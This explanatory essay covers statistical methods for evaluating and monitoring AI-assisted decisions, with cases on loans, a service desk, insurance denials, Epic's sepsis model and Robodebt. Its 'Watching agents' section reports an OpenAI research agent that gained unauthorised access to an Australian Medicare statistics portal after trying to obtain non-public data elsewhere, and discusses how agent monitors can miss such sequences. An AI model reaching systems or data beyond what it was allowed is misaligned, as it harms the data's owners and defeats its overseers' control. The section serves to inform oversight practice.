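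Deciding cases by lottery is harder to defend when it withholds something people need or imposes something they don't want. A child-protection hotline could investigate a few randomly chosen calls that it would normally dismiss, although some families would face intrusive visits as a result. But it would be wrong for the hotline to ignore a random share of the calls it considers dangerous.

Deciding treatment by lottery is unacceptable in some settings. After a cardiac arrest, for example, treatment decisions determine which patients' recoveries can be observed, but few people would want chance to decide who stays on life support. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' judgments of what would have happened under a different treatment decision. This adds no risk for patients, but the labels are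 opinions. If the treating doctors were too pessimistic, experts with the same training may make the same mistake.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

An organisation with several decision-makers may already have useful evidence in its records. Suppose the lender assigned applications to its loan officers at random before it had an AI system. A strict officer and a lenient one each handled 1,000.

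| Officer | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Lenient | 800 | 740 | 60 |
| Difference | 200 | 170 | 30 |

The two officers had similar applicants, so the lenient officer's 200 extra approvals show what happens to people the strict officer would have declined. Of these 200 borrowers, 170 (85%) repaid, which suggests that the strict officer was turning away profitable customers. The margin of error is about nine points, so the lender would want more cases to be sure. The estimate is about as precise as one from a month of random approvals, but obtaining it causes no extra defaults.

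Economists call this a leniency design. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain how to use it, with patent examiners as their main example. Several conditions have to hold:

- Assignment has to be random, or close to it. Patent applications in the United States go first to a specialist unit, so examiners are comparable only within a unit. The lender shouldn't compare an officer who handles mortgages with one who handles car loans.
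- The officers have to differ in how often they approve similar applicants.
- The officer may affect the outcome only through the decision. If the lenient officer also gives budgeting advice, her borrowers may repay because of the advice.
- The lenient officer should generally approve the people the strict one would approve. If each approves many people the other would decline, the difference of 200 doesn't represent one group of applicants.

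Having many officers with few cases each brings back the bias that the method was meant to remove. If an officer has handled only ten applications, approving one more raises her measured approval rate by ten points, so her apparent leniency partly reflects how good her applicants were. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore recommend leaving each case out when calculating the officer's leniency for that case. When they reanalysed a study of patents and start-up companies this way, the main finding held, but the size and precision of the estimates changed.

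An organisation can also use differences between reviewers to test an AI system. Lakkaraju and colleagues applied a version of this method, called contraction, to bail decisions. The lender could take the lenient officer's 800 approvals and remove the 200 its model rates riskiest. If only 20 of the remaining 600 borrowers defaulted, the model would have done better than the strict officer, who had 30 defaults among the same number of approvals.

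A single AI system with a fixed cut-off produces no such differences. The lender could create them by moving the cut-off slightly up or down at random for each application.

### How much can the records establish?

The 85% repayment rate applies to the applicants on whom the two officers disagree. It doesn't automatically apply to the 200 in every 1,000 whom both would decline. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out when the same records can reveal the rate for everybody with the same recorded characteristics. Their formula is:

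repayment rate = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two things vary together. Z identifies the officer, D is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a declined one, and DY is 1 if the applicant was approved and repaid. With two officers, the formula reduces to 170/200, or 85%.

To apply this figure to all 1,000 applicants, the lender has to assume that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the officer's influence on approval is unrelated to the chance of repaying. Here, that would mean 110 of the 200 applicants both officers decline would have repaid, although nobody has seen any of them do so. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and also derive ranges that don't need it. From the lenient officer's records, the lender can tell that between 740 and 940 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. With the strict officer's records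 alone, the range is 570 to 970, twice as wide.

If every officer declines a certain kind of applicant, comparing officers won't show how those applicants would have done. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, suggest learning from experts' decisions in cases where they consistently agree. This assumes that experts are right when they agree. The researchers acknowledge that experts can share false beliefs or biases, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

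Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask more broadly how accurate and fair any algorithm could be, given only the observed outcomes. If approvals may have depended on unrecorded facts, the data generally give only a range of answers. An exact answer requires that the recorded information accounts for any link between approval and outcome, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A lottery meets the first condition by design and the second if everyone has some chance, but ordinary decisions by loan officers may meet neither.

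Even without these conditions, the lender can sometimes prove that its system isn't the most accurate available. The lender assumes that every unseen outcome would have supported the system, then checks whether another rule still does better. Suppose the system recommended declining 1,000 applicants of one kind, but officers approved 600 of them and 550 of those repaid. Even if the other 400 would all have defaulted, approving all 1,000 would have been right 550 times, and declining them all only 450 times.

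This result weights both kinds of error equally, which makes it less useful to a lender than it sounds. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, approving all 1,000 could still lose 1,250 units in the worst case. Liu and colleagues also require that the alternative doesn't widen the gap in approval rates between groups. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they haven't yet published an application to real data.

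### Checking a random sample

The service desk has an easier problem than the lender, because it can find out whether any reply was wrong by checking it. If somebody checks 400 randomly chosen replies and finds 16 wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, give or take 1.9 points, assuming the checker is right. At three minutes each, the checks take 20 hours. Halving the margin would require four times as many replies, or 80 hours. The total number of replies hardly matters, so a desk that sent a million a month would need about the same sample.

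When the desk checks a simple random sample, most of the replies it reads are correct. It can find more errors by checking risky replies at a higher rate, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose 1,000 of the month's replies are about warranties, and the desk checks 200 of those and 200 of the rest.

| Replies | Sent | Checked | Found wrong | Each checked reply stands for | Estimated total wrong |
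|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranties | 1,000 | 200 | 44 | 5 | 220 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 48 | – | 400 |

The desk weights each reply by one divided by its chance of selection, which gives an estimated error rate of 4%, give or take 1.8 points. Without weighting, it would report 12% (48 of 400), three times the true rate. The weighted estimate is about as precise as the one from the simple sample, but the desk has found 48 errors to learn from instead of 16.

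The desk can take this too far and check too few of the other replies. If it checked only 20 of those 9,000, each would stand for 450, and a single error among them would raise the estimated error rate by 4.5 percentage points. If it checked none, it would learn nothing about most of its work. Replies that the desk checks because a customer complained also shouldn't count towards the random sample.

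### Combining a sample with an AI judge

The desk can make its estimate more precise by using an AI judge that has scored all 10,000 replies. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which starts with the judge's count and corrects it with the human sample:

e = J̄<sub>all</sub> + (Ȳ<sub>sample</sub> − J̄<sub>sample</sub>)

Here e is the estimated error rate, J̄<sub>all</sub> is the share of all replies that the judge flags, Ȳ<sub>sample</sub> is the share of the sample that a person finds wrong, and J̄<sub>sample</sub> is the share of the same sample that the judge flags. The part in brackets measures the judge's bias. Unlike the earlier correction for a judge's count, this method doesn't need separate estimates of how often the judge misses errors or raises false alarms. If the sample is random, the estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is.

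The desk's estimate may not be precise, though. With the judge that catches 70% of wrong replies and wrongly flags 3% of right ones, the estimate varies with how often the judge and the person disagree. The judge misses an error in 1.2% of all replies (0.04 × 0.30) and raises a false alarm in 2.9% (0.96 × 0.03), so they disagree on about 4.1%. This disagreement rate is as hard to estimate as the 4% error rate. The variance, the square of the estimate's typical error, is about 5% higher than with the sample alone.

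The tuned version gives the judge less influence, using a weight λ:

e = Ȳ<sub>sample</sub> − λ(J̄<sub>sample</sub> − J̄<sub>all</sub>)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is 0.48, because 49% of flagged replies are wrong, compared with 1% of unflagged ones. Each extra flagged reply in the sample therefore adds about half an error on average.

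For example, suppose the judge flags 5.7% of all replies, but a sample of 400 contains 27 flagged replies (6.75%) and 18 wrong ones (4.5%). The sample has too many flagged replies, so it probably has too many wrong ones. The plain version subtracts the whole excess in flagged replies from the 4.5% and gives 3.4%. The tuned version subtracts about half of it and gives 4.0%, which is the true rate.

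The gain depends on the correlation r between the judge's flags and real errors:

r² = (0.028 − 0.04 × 0.0568)² / (0.04 × 0.96 × 0.0568 × 0.9432) ≈ 0.32

In this calculation, 0.028 is the share of all replies that are both wrong and flagged, and 0.0568 is the share flagged. The tuned version reduces the variance by r² × (1 − 400/10,000), or about 31%. Without the judge, the desk would need to check about 580 replies to be equally precise, so the judge saves about nine hours of work. A judge that caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged only 1% of right replies would cut the variance by about two-thirds.

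The desk can do better still by running the judge before drawing the sample. It could then check 85 flagged replies and 315 unflagged ones, and weight the results as it did for warranties.

| How the desk uses 400 human checks | Variance compared with the sample alone | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 100% | 1.9 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 105% | 2.0 points |
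| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 69% | 1.6 points |
| Sample chosen using the judge's flags | 48% | 1.3 points |

The last method would also find about 46 wrong replies instead of 16. These figures assume the desk already knows roughly how good its judge is. In practice, it has to estimate λ or choose the sample sizes from a small number of errors, so the real gains will be a little smaller.

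The lender can combine its model with random approvals in the same way. The model predicts repayment for all 4,000 declined applicants, and the lender uses the outcomes of the 80 random loans to correct those predictions. It could not correct them without those loans or some other evidence about the declined applicants.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of appeals upheld is a poor estimate of how often an organisation's decisions are wrong, because people with a good reason to complain are more likely to do so. Appeals arrive without the organisation having to draw a sample, which makes them tempting to use as evidence. Suppose customers make 20 complaints about the desk's replies in a month and the desk upholds 18. That is 90% of the complaints, but the audit sample suggests that only about 4% of all replies are wrong.

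In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, the complaint claims that the tool has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* explains that the 90% comes from denials that were reversed on review.

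A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's naviHealth told CBS News that the tool guides discussions about the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a question to be settled later in the case. Claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith are going ahead, and the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its internal oversight of the tool. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is a reason to investigate, but it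 doesn't show how many denials were wrong. The case was still going on in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

Even if both of the plaintiffs' figures are correct, they don't establish a 90% error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Very different error rates could produce this result:

| True error rate | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | Appeals won |
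|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 2 of 9,500 (0.02%) | 18 of 20 |
| 50% | 18 of 5,000 (0.36%) | 2 of 5,000 (0.04%) | 18 of 20 |
| 90% | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 18 of 20 |

The 90% figure is right only if wrongly and rightly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the appeals show only that between 18 and 9,998 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. The low number of appeals is also weak evidence that UnitedHealth's denials were right if, as the plaintiffs argue, many elderly patients lack the knowledge or resources to appeal.

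The result of an appeal isn't always a reliable label. An insurer may reverse a denial because it receives medical evidence that the first reviewer didn't have, or because arguing costs more than paying. It may also be wrong to reject an appeal. The lead plaintiff's family says that UnitedHealth rejected his appeal and that he then paid about $150,000 for care until his death.

Appeals are more informative when more people make them. The US health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, a different kind of decision from ending a stay, as in the lawsuit. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) reports that 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, which is at least 17%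 of all denials (18% × 95%). That justifies the inspector general's concern, but we can't tell from the appeals how many of the 82% of denials that nobody appealed were wrong.

LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* cites a 97% reversal rate for naviHealth and other contractors as a measure of how often their tools are wrong. LeadingAge represents care providers, and its claim goes further than the evidence allows. Reversal rates vary between services and insurers. According to the hospital association AHA, insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, with rates ranging from 14% to 86%. These differences could come from the quality of the denials, which ones were appealed, or how readily insurers reverse their decisions.

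An insurer could estimate its real error rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If they reviewed 400 of the 9,980 in the example and judged 40 to be wrong, the estimated error rate for all 9,980 would be 10%, give or take 2.9 percentage points. Including the 18 successful appeals would barely change the estimate.

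## How does monitoring show that a system is getting worse?

Monitoring shows that a system is getting worse when somebody repeats the same measurement and the result worsens by more than chance would explain. A single estimate, such as the service desk's 4% error rate, can't show a decline. The desk has to repeat the check every month, and it needs a rule for which changes to investigate.

### Four kinds of change

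Engineers use "drift" to mean a change in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. The model and the way staff use it can also change.

| What changes | Example | Visible at once | Visible only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More customers ask about warranties | The mix of questions | Whether the extra replies are right |
| Relation of inputs to outcomes | In a recession, applicants with the same records default more often | Almost nothing in the applications | Repayments |
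| Model | The provider releases a new version | Different answers to a fixed set of test questions | The error rate on real cases |
| Use by staff | Supervisors approve drafts faster | Time per draft, and the share sent unchanged | How many wrong drafts they now miss |

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines drift using p(x), how common each kind of input is, and p(y | x), the probability of outcome y for input x. In covariate shift, only p(x) changes, as when a lender attracts more self-employed applicants. In concept drift, only p(y | x) changes, as when self-employed applicants start to default more often.

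A change in the mix of inputs can raise the error rate even if the AI handles each kind of input as well as before. In the audit sample, the desk's AI got 22% of warranty replies wrong and 2% of the others. If warranty questions rise from 1,000 to 2,000 of the month's 10,000 questions, the desk sends 440 + 160 = 600 wrong replies, and its error rate rises from 4% to 6%. The desk could notice the new mix within days, without checking any replies.

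Provider updates are a different problem. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to adapt to vendors' rapid releases. An organisation can test each new version on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Suppose the desk keeps 200 of these, and a new version fails 12 that the old one got right but fixes three that the old one got wrong. If each of the 15 changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a failure, the chance of 12 or more failures would be less than 2%. The desk therefore has good reason to delay the update. A good score would be less informative, because the fixed set doesn't include questions that customers have only recently started asking.

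### A control chart for the service desk

A control chart plots a repeated measurement against a limit that it should rarely cross by chance. The desk checks 400 random replies a month and expects 16 to be wrong. A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations above the average:

16 + 3 × √(400 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 27.8

That is 6.9% of the sample, so the alarm sounds at 28 errors. If the true error rate stays at 4%, the alarm sounds by chance about once in 25 years.

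The chart is also slow to detect a real decline. If the true error rate rises to 6%, the average sample contains 24 errors, and only 23% of samples contain the 28 or more that trigger the alarm. The average wait for an alarm is 4.4 months, and one time in five there is still no alarm after six months. During the wait, the desk sends 200 more wrong replies a month than before.

A cumulative sum chart shows a decline faster because it adds up evidence from several months. Each month, the desk subtracts 20 (halfway between 16 and 24) from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The desk investigates when the total reaches 10.

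| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 20 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | +5 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | +4 | 12 (alarm) |

None of these months would have triggered the ordinary chart. The desk could also check more replies, at three minutes each.

| Method | Checking time per month | Average wait if the rate rises to 6% | Average time between false alarms |
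|---|---|---|---|
| 400 replies, alarm at 28 errors | 20 hours | 4.4 months | 25 years |
| 400 replies, cumulative sum | 20 hours | 3.2 months | 31 years |
| 800 replies, alarm at 49 errors | 40 hours | 2.2 months | 33 years |

The desk should probably start with the cumulative sum, since it needs no extra checking.

The desk can also get faster warnings by accepting more false alarms. If it lowers the ordinary chart's limit to 24 errors, the average wait at a 6% error rate falls to 1.9 months, but a false alarm comes about every two and a half years. That seems a fair trade for one chart. But if the desk watches 20 unrelated measures with the same false-alarm rate, it will get at least one false alarm in half of all months. Staff have to investigate each one, and after a few wasted days they may start to ignore alarms. The desk might also rewrite good instructions in response to a false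 alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many monitors.

More generally, they argue that organisations should know the error rates of their monitoring, as the desk does here. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposals cover predictive models but not generative AI, so they apply more directly to the lender's scoring model than to the desk's drafts.

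An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in one part of the work. Suppose the AI's error rate on warranties rises from 22% to 33% and nothing else changes. The overall rate rises only to 5.1%, and the ordinary chart triggers an alarm in about one month in 17. If the desk instead checks 200 warranty replies a month and plots them separately, with an alarm at 62 errors, it will get an alarm in about three months in four.

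A chart can be stable even when a system performs badly. If the AI had got 15% of replies wrong since its launch, the chart's baseline would be 15% and the alarm would rarely sound. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend two separate tests: whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, and whether it meets a fixed minimum.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

The lender can use the model's own risk scores to estimate how many of this month's loans will default, without waiting a year. If the average score of its 6,000 new borrowers is 5%, it should expect 300 defaults. If riskier people start to apply and the average rises to 7%, it should expect 420. The desk can make a similar estimate from its mix of questions, and could have predicted the rise to 6% from the number of warranty questions alone.

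These estimates are sound only if p(y | x) hasn't changed. Suppose a recession raises every borrower's risk by 60%, but the applications look the same. The model still gives an average score of 5% and the lender still expects 300 defaults, but 480 borrowers will default. The lender can't detect the error today because nothing it can see has changed. In the same way, if the company rewrites its warranty terms and nobody updates the AI's documents, the desk's estimate stays at 4% however many warranty replies are wrong. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests based only on inputs depend on this assumption, and that organisations usually can't verify it without labels.

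Input tests can also raise alarms about harmless changes. With 10,000 applications a month, the lender can reliably detect that the share of applicants under 30 has risen from 25% to 27%, but the change may not affect defaults. Dolin and colleagues would then test whether the model's performance has fallen.

Early outcomes are a useful compromise. Of the 300 borrowers who default, 100 do so in the first four months, so the lender can plot four-month defaults for each month's loans and set an alarm at the usual limit, which would be 130. If the recession raises defaults by 60% at every loan age, the lender will see about 160 and almost certainly get an alarm, eight months before the full results. This method also assumes that early defaults keep the same relation to later ones. That assumption would fail if the lender started to offer new borrowers a six-month payment holiday.

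### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes health-record software, shows why an organisation needs its own baseline. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found that the model missed most sepsis cases. It also calculated the model's AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. The model's AUC at the hospitals was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

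The Epic sepsis model was less accurate than claimed, but this doesn't show that it had got worse. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise. Patients also differ between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also from the university, reports lower performance at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. To detect a decline, a hospital has to compare the model's current results with its earlier results there, using the same definition of sepsis.

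Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems.

| Version | Epic's AUC | Hospitals' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in the 2021 study; 0.65–0.84 in the 2026 study |
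| Second | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

The second version did better at every site, and Epic's own figures for it were much closer to the hospitals' results. It still produces many false alarms. When the hospitals set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

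*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the model's second version in a Massachusetts hospital group for nearly six months in 2024. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so they couldn't distort the baseline by acting on them. Weekly checks found no drift, but the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through the year could easily mistake the resulting shift in AUC for a change in the model.

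### Watching agents

An agent's steps can each be acceptable and still add up to something harmful. Suppose the lender's agent may pay out up to $5,000 without approval, and it makes two $5,000 payments to the same borrower on one day. A monitor that checks each payment against the limit will pass both. The agent might also search a payroll service under several spellings of an applicant's name until it finds a match. One search is routine, but six in a row suggest that the agent may have found the wrong person. The monitor therefore has to follow each case from beginning to end.

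Following whole cases can also reduce the number of false alarms. The lender's agent takes 120,000 steps a month. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff review 1,200 alerts. At ten minutes each, that takes 200 hours, more than one full-time reviewer works in a month. If the monitor instead judges each of the 10,000 applications as a whole and wrongly flags 1%, staff review 100 alerts in about 17 hours. But judging a whole case may take more computing, and a verdict at the end of the case comes too late to stop a payment. High-risk steps therefore need a check before they take effect, and that check needs to take account of the earlier steps.

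Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare monitoring AI agents to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They recommend closer monitoring for agents whose mistakes would do more harm. They also describe how the AI company Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for its real-time checks on model outputs from 23% to about 1%, by running a light check on every output and a heavier one only on those the light check flags. An organisation that copies this should also send a random sample of the unflagged outputs to the heavier check.

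Even a leading AI company can take a long time to detect a problem. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents the government released.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
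|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |

Just before the agent reached the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. A monitor that followed the sequence could have flagged that attempt as a warning. OpenAI's records were good enough to reveal the incident, but OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past runs. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that this review began only after a separate incident in July.

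OpenAI sent its email 29 days after its internal record, a delay that faster detection wouldn't have shortened. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved. Both accounts reported no access to individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

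The Australian government has since accepted a review's recommendations, which would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose these incidents.

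## How does a detected error become a lasting change?

A detected error leads to lasting change when somebody finds its cause, fixes it, tests the fix, and records the lesson where it will outlast the next software update or resignation. Many organisations stop before completing these steps. Two government systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, kept making false claims against people on benefits while evidence of the errors accumulated.

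### One wrong reply

Suppose the service desk tells a customer that her dishwasher's warranty has expired, when it has another year left. She complains, and a supervisor confirms that the AI confused the company's two warranty schemes.

The desk first has to limit the harm, so somebody checks every warranty draft until the desk finds the cause. Checking 1,000 drafts a month at three minutes each takes 50 hours. Staff also search the log for the same mistake and write to the other customers who received it.

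Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention, which changes what happens in one case or for a limited time, from reconfiguring the system, which lasts. The extra checks are an intervention. Herrmann argues that if people have to intervene repeatedly, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the AI.

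To do that, the desk needs to know why the reply was wrong.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The AI retrieved an outdated document | Replace the document |
| Instructions | The prompt describes only one of the two schemes | Rewrite the prompt |
| Workflow | The AI never received the purchase date | Connect it to the order records |
| Model | It had everything it needed and still chose the wrong scheme | Change the model, or let ordinary software work out the expiry date |
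| Reviewer | A supervisor approved the draft after five seconds | Give reviewers fewer drafts or more time |

Several of these can be true at once. A supervisor's haste explains why the error reached the customer, but not why the AI made it. The desk can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and rerunning the customer's message several times, since the AI's answers vary. If the AI gets it wrong in 14 of 20 runs with the old prompt and in 1 of 20 with a prompt that describes both schemes, the prompt was probably the main cause.

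The new prompt could also introduce errors into replies that were correct, so the desk tries it on the 200 warranty questions in its audit sample, 44 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Suppose it corrects 28 of the 44 but gets three of the other 156 wrong. Each sampled question represents five from the month, so the prompt would correct 140 errors and add 15, reducing wrong warranty replies from 220 a month to 95. That estimate is probably optimistic, because staff wrote the prompt with these failures in mind. A fresh sample of 200 next month is a fairer test. If the estimate holds, that sample should contain about 19 errors instead of 44, and chance would be unlikely to explain so large a drop.

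Finally, the desk records the error, its cause, the change, the test results and who approved it. Without the reason on record, somebody tidying the prompt next year may delete the sentence that fixed the problem.

### Where to keep the lesson

The desk could store what it learned in at least six places, and it could lose the lesson from any of them.

| Store | How the lesson gets there | How the desk could lose it |
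|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Someone retrains the model on corrected replies | The provider retires the model, or later training weakens the lesson |
| Prompts and rules | Someone edits them | A new model follows the same words differently, or a later edit contradicts them |
| An agent's memory (notes it saves for later tasks) | The agent saves a note after a correction | The agent doesn't retrieve the note, or someone clears the memory |
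| A test set of past failures | Someone adds the question and the right answer | Nobody runs the tests, or the right answer changes |
| Written procedure | Someone updates the manual | Staff don't read it, or the work changes and the manual doesn't |
| Staff skill | People investigate and correct errors themselves | They leave, or get out of practice |

The test set doesn't correct anything by itself, but it can show that another store has failed, for instance when a new model doesn't follow the sentence about the second scheme. So I would keep each important lesson in at least two places, one that changes what the AI does and a test that shows whether that change still works.

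Some lessons should expire. If the company merges its two warranty schemes, the old tests will mark correct replies as wrong, and old evidence will make the desk slower to adapt. Each entry needs a date, a reason and somebody responsible for removing it.

### Why another prohibition may not help

Li and Zhao object to adding a prohibition after each incident because the forbidden action is often right in other cases. In their example, a customer wanted a refund amount and got sympathy. If 70 of 100 upset customers want sympathy first and 30 just want the amount, a rule to begin with sympathy fails 30 of them and a rule against it fails 70. Neither rule depends on what the customer needs, which should decide the response.

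Their method, O-I-B-A-R (open, is, but, action, result), is meant to find such facts. Staff state a judgment that could fail ("open"), a condition in which it works ("is") and a real case in which it failed ("but"). They then look for the one fact that separates the success from the failure. When the AI doesn't know that fact about a new customer, it should look it up, ask the customer, or pass the case to a person. For example, the rule "escalate complex cases" becomes "escalate when you can't tell what the customer needs", which is easier to follow.

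The AI then acts, and staff examine the result, which may confirm the rule, show that a threshold needs to change, or reveal a fact that nobody had considered. For example, if a customer is angry that other people got larger refunds than she did, the desk may have to consider fairness as well as need.

This plausibly explains why rulebooks grow without improving, but the method is untested. Li and Zhao acknowledge that a failure may have several causes and that experts may disagree about which fact mattered. A flat prohibition is still right for something that is never acceptable, such as sending one customer's address to another.

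### How a pump manufacturer turned AI findings into rules

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a pump manufacturer that moved lessons from an AI system into rules people could read. Its customer-service team monitors the pumps through sensors at customers' sites. One program issues a warning when a reading passes a threshold that the team bases on earlier malfunctions. Another uses machine learning to find unusual readings that no rule covers.

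When the machine-learning program flagged something, service technicians and data analysts looked for the cause. If they found it, they took steps to protect the customer's pump and then added a rule to the first program. Later warnings from that rule were easier to understand than the machine-learning program's warnings, because staff could see what had triggered them. A written rule should also survive if the company replaces its machine-learning model. The technicians learned about data analysis and the analysts learned about pumps, so the lessons were in people's heads as well as in the software.

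The team's findings were harder to spread beyond the team. The departments that design and build the pumps could use them to make the pumps more durable, but the team had to pass information on through a formal reporting system. Herrmann recommends adding easier ways to share it. The case comes from interviews and group discussions, so it is good evidence that the practice is workable, but not of how many breakdowns it prevents.

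Organisations also have to decide who may change the rules. In Herrmann's other case, which concerns maintenance warnings for plant machinery, managers considered letting only a few selected employees change the warning thresholds, because workers might alter them to avoid maintenance jobs. Machine operators objected that these employees would know too little about individual machines. One option was to let operators make trial changes, which a team would check against past cases before making them permanent. The desk could handle supervisors' edits to its prompts in the same way.

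### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed calculation rather than learning from data, so only people could correct it, but they left it uncorrected for nearly five years. The scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

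Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income during her 13 fortnights on benefits. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The robodebt scheme would count that average as unreported income in each fortnight she spent on benefits, and demand money back. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

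Officials had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In 2014, the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That November, the Department of Social Services, which had the legal expertise, obtained advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts.

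This evidence didn't reach the ministers who approved the scheme. After Social Services objected, Human Services removed the references to averaging from a draft brief. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 also left out averaging, and stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet.

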